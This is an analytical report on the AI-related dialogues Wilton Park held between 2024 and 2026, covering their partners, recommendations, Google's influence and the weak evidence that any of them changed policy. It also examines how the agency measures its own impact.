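Wilton Park has held at least four dialogues wholly or partly on AI since December 2024. Their published reports mostly cover how governments can use AI and how to limit particular harms. None is mainly about the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Participants in Wilton Park's dialogues often say that attending affected their work, but there is no known case of a law or government decision being firmly traced to one of the AI dialogues.

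### Early work and the 2023 summit

In an early project, Wilton Park and the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, ran workshops on the UK government's AI strategy. The sponsors were GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then the government's advisory body on data and AI. According to RUSI's *UK Government's Future UK AI Strategy*, the workshops brought together senior officials from across Whitehall to compare what their departments had learned and work out how existing guidance could become a single strategy for the public sector.

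RUSI gives no date for the workshops, but it mentions a forthcoming government plan to make the UK a global centre for "responsible AI". Ministers used nearly the same words when they announced the National AI Strategy in March 2021, and they published the strategy that September, so the workshops probably took place in 2020 or early 2021.

By mid-2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, had proposed an international summit on AI safety. That year Rich Roberts, a Wilton Park programme director, argued in his essay *Artificial intelligence* that governments should start considering international safeguards immediately. He noted the calls for a pause in AI development, and the worry that hostile actors would use a pause to get ahead. He wanted regular talks between governments, companies, academics and civil society, which is roughly the service Wilton Park sells, because a single meeting would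 soon be out of date. He mentioned the planned summit but did not claim that Wilton Park had any part in it.

There is no sign that Wilton Park had a role in preparing the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's summary of the preparations, lists six partners: the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution, the British Academy, the Royal Society, the Founders Forum and techUK. The government counted 24 preparatory events, including roundtables with think tanks, but did not name the hosts of those roundtables, so Wilton Park could have had a minor role. A major role is unlikely, since the government had good reason to thank its own agency by name.

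### Africa, December 2024

The first of the recent dialogues took place at Wiston House on 2–4 December 2024. Its main partners were Google and the FCDO, and its associate partners were the African Observatory on Responsible AI and the African Leadership University. African officials, academics, companies and aid organisations discussed how AI could speed up development. One speaker described a service in Kenya that answers more than 12,000 questions a day from expectant mothers and passes the serious ones to a human.

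Wilton Park's *Successfully Harnessing AI in Africa* (2025) lists ten priority actions, including national AI strategies, investment in data centres and an African framework for ethical AI. Participants also recommended an African AI Safety Summit. Two of the actions have a named lead, which is rare in these reports. Google was to lead on a blueprint for national training plans, and the FCDO on a plan for using AI in African science.

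Google had a good deal of influence on the material. It opened the discussions by presenting a policy blueprint for Africa that it had commissioned from a consultancy, and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, closed the first day with a talk. On the last day, according to Wilton Park's *Day 3*, small groups considered how to "turbocharge" existing African projects, including by using Google's technologies.

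### Weapons of mass destruction, June 2025

On 2–4 June 2025 Wilton Park and Canada's foreign ministry held a workshop on technologies that could help or hinder the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Canada was then president of the Global Partnership, a G7-led group of 31 members that works to stop the spread of such weapons and their materials. AI was one of four technologies on the agenda, alongside quantum technology, synthetic biology and industrial 3D printing. Non-proliferation specialists met technology companies and academics.

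The participants' main complaint was that earlier efforts had been piecemeal. Wilton Park's *The Good, the Bad, and the Actionable* (2025) recommends that the Global Partnership scan regularly for new risks, adopt a common method for assessing them, and work with technology companies on the companies' own assessments. It notes that leading AI firms build safeguards into their language models, but smaller start-ups may not know what to guard against. It also recommends evaluating and monitoring AI models for this kind of misuse.

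These few sentences are the closest that any of the four reports comes to frontier safety. One of them describes AI safety institutes as "designed to compel companies to share information with government", which is doubtful because Britain's institute, the first, had relied on voluntary access to companies' models.

Wilton Park's annual report later said the workshop examined how AI could be used against dangerous new technologies, but AI is less prominent in the workshop's own report. No event title in the 2025/26 schedule mentions AI. Several events cover related subjects, such as cyber regulation and competition in science and technology, and AI may well have come up at those or at one of the closed events.

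### Childhood and AI, April 2026

At the April 2026 dialogue with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the NSPCC, participants discussed sexual abuse images made with AI, emotional dependence on chatbots and AI's effect on learning. They heard that counselling sessions about AI at Childline, the NSPCC's helpline, had risen by 200%. The young people said they deeply distrusted politicians and technology companies, who they felt rarely consulted them or did so only for show.

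Participants made about 40 suggestions, some overlapping. They wanted a network called Youth TechNet to connect young advocates with government and companies, a UK institute to set standards for AI that supports children's development, and safety tests before young people can use a product. Other ideas included a kite mark for child-friendly AI and an international summit on AI and child safety.

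Wilton Park's advance notice said that "the advent of Artificial General Intelligence" would change the world these children grow up in. (The term usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) A nearly identical sentence in the July report refers only to the rapid development and deployment of AI, and the report does not discuss general intelligence. Participants may have found present harms more pressing, or the rapporteur may have left the subject out.

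### AI in government, May 2026

Google and the FCDO returned as partners for the May 2026 dialogue on AI in emerging economies. Representatives came from 17 countries in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, according to *Trust, Technology and Global Partnerships*, chief executive Cargill's newsletter for that month. Participants thought that overstretched public services could suffer as much from failing to adopt AI as from adopting it. They warned about officials using AI tools without approval and pilot projects that lead to nothing further. Their four priority actions were a "trust playbook" for governments, a shared record of what has worked and what has failed, training for officials, and new ways to pay for computing infrastructure.

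Google had a larger role here than a funder usually does. One of its employees collaborated on the report, and a study it had commissioned from the consultancy PwC was one of the starting points for discussion. The report's opening highlights include a call for governments to advance "four enablers": cloud-first policies, AI skills, modern data systems and risk-based regulation. Google, which sells cloud computing, has almost exactly the same four pillars in its own *AI Sprinters* framework, which speakers had presented at the start.

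Yet the session summaries contain much advice that a cloud company would be unlikely to ask for, such as that governments should spread their work across several providers, consider open-source software, negotiate exit terms and make binding rules for high-risk AI in public administration. If Google tried to remove unwelcome advice from the report, it did not remove all of it. But the highlights, which are all that a busy minister is likely to read, don't mention binding rules or dependence on a single supplier.

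There are also reasons to doubt that the report is a reliable record of the meeting. AI tools drafted part of the text, though the rapporteur, Persons, says he did all the analysis himself. An unattributed quotation, "Governments can lead by example to promote AI use," heads the opening remarks in both this report and the one on the 2024 Africa dialogue. The account of DeepMind's talk also repeats several of the earlier report's phrases about AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A speaker may have reused old material, but it seems more likely that the repetition came from the drafting.

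The passage about AlphaFold is the only one headed "frontier AI". It covers drug discovery and farming, but not whether developers can control more capable systems. This is partly because of the subject, since most of the governments present will buy AI rather than build it. The published reports therefore contain almost nothing on what officials and companies have said to each other at Wiston House about the risks of the most powerful models.

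Cargill promised that a new study of how to promote trust in AI, and in governments' use of it, would be "a major follow up" to the May meeting. The September report recommends surveys of public trust but gives no update on the study, which may still be under way.

### How Wilton Park measures its impact

Wilton Park surveys partners and participants 6, 12 and 24 months after a dialogue. It averages their ratings on several measures into an impact score, which was 83% for surveys collected between April 2025 and January 2026. The benchmark is 70%, roughly Wilton Park's own score in the first year of the system. Staff also conduct interviews and write case studies.

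A separate feedback survey covers the event itself, including the food and facilitation. In 2025/26, 92% of respondents said the dialogue had shared new knowledge, while 41% agreed that it had "helped inform policy or programmatic change", down from 44% the year before.

The 41% is the share of people who said yes to one question about change. The 83% is an average rating, and it does not mean that 83% of dialogues or participants changed a policy. Wilton Park does not publish the measures behind the score or their weights, but it groups the evidence it collects under headings that include networks, shared knowledge and research as well as policy. A high average could therefore include a much lower score for policy. For example, a dialogue that scored 95% for new contacts, 95% for new knowledge and 59% for policy would average 83% if the three counted equally.

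Timing probably matters too, because participants seem to fill in the feedback form soon after the event, when few policies could have changed, whereas the impact survey gives them up to two years. An academic with no policy to change can also truthfully answer no to the policy question after a very useful meeting. The 41% may therefore underestimate eventual influence.

Both figures may also be too high, because people who got something out of a dialogue are more likely to answer a survey about it, and partners who commissioned a dialogue have an interest in believing that it worked. Wilton Park sent the feedback survey after 51 of its 65 dialogues, and 62% of the people it asked replied. If those 51 dialogues were of average size, about half of the year's participants answered, and only about a fifth of all participants are known to have said that their dialogue informed a policy or programme.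 Wilton Park gives no response rate with the impact score.

Even if everyone responded, the surveys could not show that Wilton Park caused a change. An official who is already drafting a policy may attend a dialogue because of that work, finish the draft afterwards and sincerely report that the dialogue helped. Wilton Park would need to know what similar officials did without attending, and it currently has no such comparison group. It could ask people who accepted an invitation but had to drop out, though the comparison would be rough because they may be busier or less interested than those who attended.

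The score is also of little use for judging the AI work. Science and technology scored highest of 12 themes, at 86%, but the lowest scored 82%, so the measure barely distinguishes between themes. It also excludes the dialogues of April and May 2026, because their first surveys were not due until October and November.

In 2023 the UK government's reviewers concluded that Wilton Park "needs to do more to demonstrate discrete and tangible impacts". They recommended a "systematic feedback loop" with the relevant policy teams and embassy staff after each event, to feed the results into policy and monitor what came of them. They also wanted Wilton Park to urgently update its theory of change, which explains how its dialogues are supposed to have an effect.

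Wilton Park has since built the survey system and says that its theory of change now guides it, which answers part of the criticism. But the reviewers suggested going back to the officials responsible for a policy, who would know whether a dialogue had changed it and could point to the paragraph that changed. The annual report includes many quotations expressing gratitude but does not count the policies changed. If the FCDO and Wilton Park keep such a record, it is not public.

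### Has any AI dialogue left a trail?

The best example of a Wilton Park meeting with a traceable effect concerns sport, not AI. In 2015 Wilton Park, the Swiss foreign ministry and the Institute for Human Rights and Business held a meeting on human rights and major sporting events such as the Olympics. It helped build agreement that an international organisation should work on the problem, and the Centre for Sport and Human Rights opened in 2018. William Rook, who runs the Centre, says the meeting "kick-started a process that eventually led to" the Centre's creation.

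That is good evidence because someone outside Wilton Park, who was in a position to know, connects a particular meeting to a particular institution. But Wilton Park chose the quotation for its own annual report, and the Institute might have founded such a centre anyway. In another case, a participant in a February 2025 interfaith dialogue reports that a parliamentary conference in Rome took up the dialogue's recommendations in a communiqué four months later. The communiqué is published, so anyone can compare it with Wilton Park's summary.

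No evidence of influence as clear as in either of these cases has come to light for the AI dialogues. The RUSI workshops come closest. RUSI says they are "likely to have played a part in the timing and formulation" of the government's AI strategy, and they did bring the right officials together shortly before it. But RUSI was an organiser and is only guessing. The AI Council, a committee that advised the government, had publicly called for a national strategy in January 2021, so ministers had a more obvious prompt. The workshops also dealt largely with AI in the public sector, while the strategy was as much about investment and business.

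The two actions from the Africa dialogue with named leaders would be the easiest to check, but the 2026 report cites the meeting without explaining what became of either. The Global Center on AI Governance, a partner and the African Observatory's parent body, lists the dialogue among its activities in its *Annual Report 2024*. Rwanda hosted a large AI summit for Africa in April 2025, four months after participants had proposed a summit on safety. This is weak evidence of influence, because governments usually need more than four months to arrange such an event. The dialogue's clearest result is another dialogue, which Google, the FCDO and Wilton Park held in 2026.

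The weapons workshop had a more promising route to influence, because its partner presided over the Global Partnership, which would have to adopt the proposed risk assessment. A decision to adopt it that cited the workshop would be strong evidence that the workshop changed policy. Wilton Park's annual report, published a year after the workshop, mentions no such decision.

The childhood dialogue had the best access to ministers. The department in charge of AI policy was a partner, and Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for AI and Online Safety, heard from young people as part of it. But the government had already begun a national consultation called *Growing up in the online world*, and any new protection for children could come from that, from Parliament or from years of campaigning. A government response that cited the dialogue, or the creation of a body called Youth TechNet, would be much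 stronger evidence of the dialogue's influence.

A later policy that matches a recommendation would not show that Wilton Park influenced it, because the reports recommend so much. The report on AI in government contains more than 100 recommendations, many as general as building skills or earning trust. Most of them will match some government's policy, whether or not its officials have attended a Wilton Park event.

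It is also too early to judge the 2026 dialogues, since the sports centre took about three years to appear. Some influence may never become public. In September 2026 Wilton Park (2026) launched a digest of its discussions, the *Wilton Park Signal*, in which Cargill explained that the agency shares its insights with "trusted colleagues and partners" in briefing notes that are usually private. An official could change their mind about AI after reading one of those notes, and outsiders might have no way to find out. This privacy is a good reason not to rule out an effect, though it is not evidence of one.

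The Ditchley Foundation has recently taken a more public approach. On 4 December 2026 it published principles for the responsible use of AI as King Charles III hosted leaders of the major AI companies, according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026). The principles may change nothing, but because they are short, public and dated, outsiders will be able to check whether companies follow them and whether governments borrow from them.
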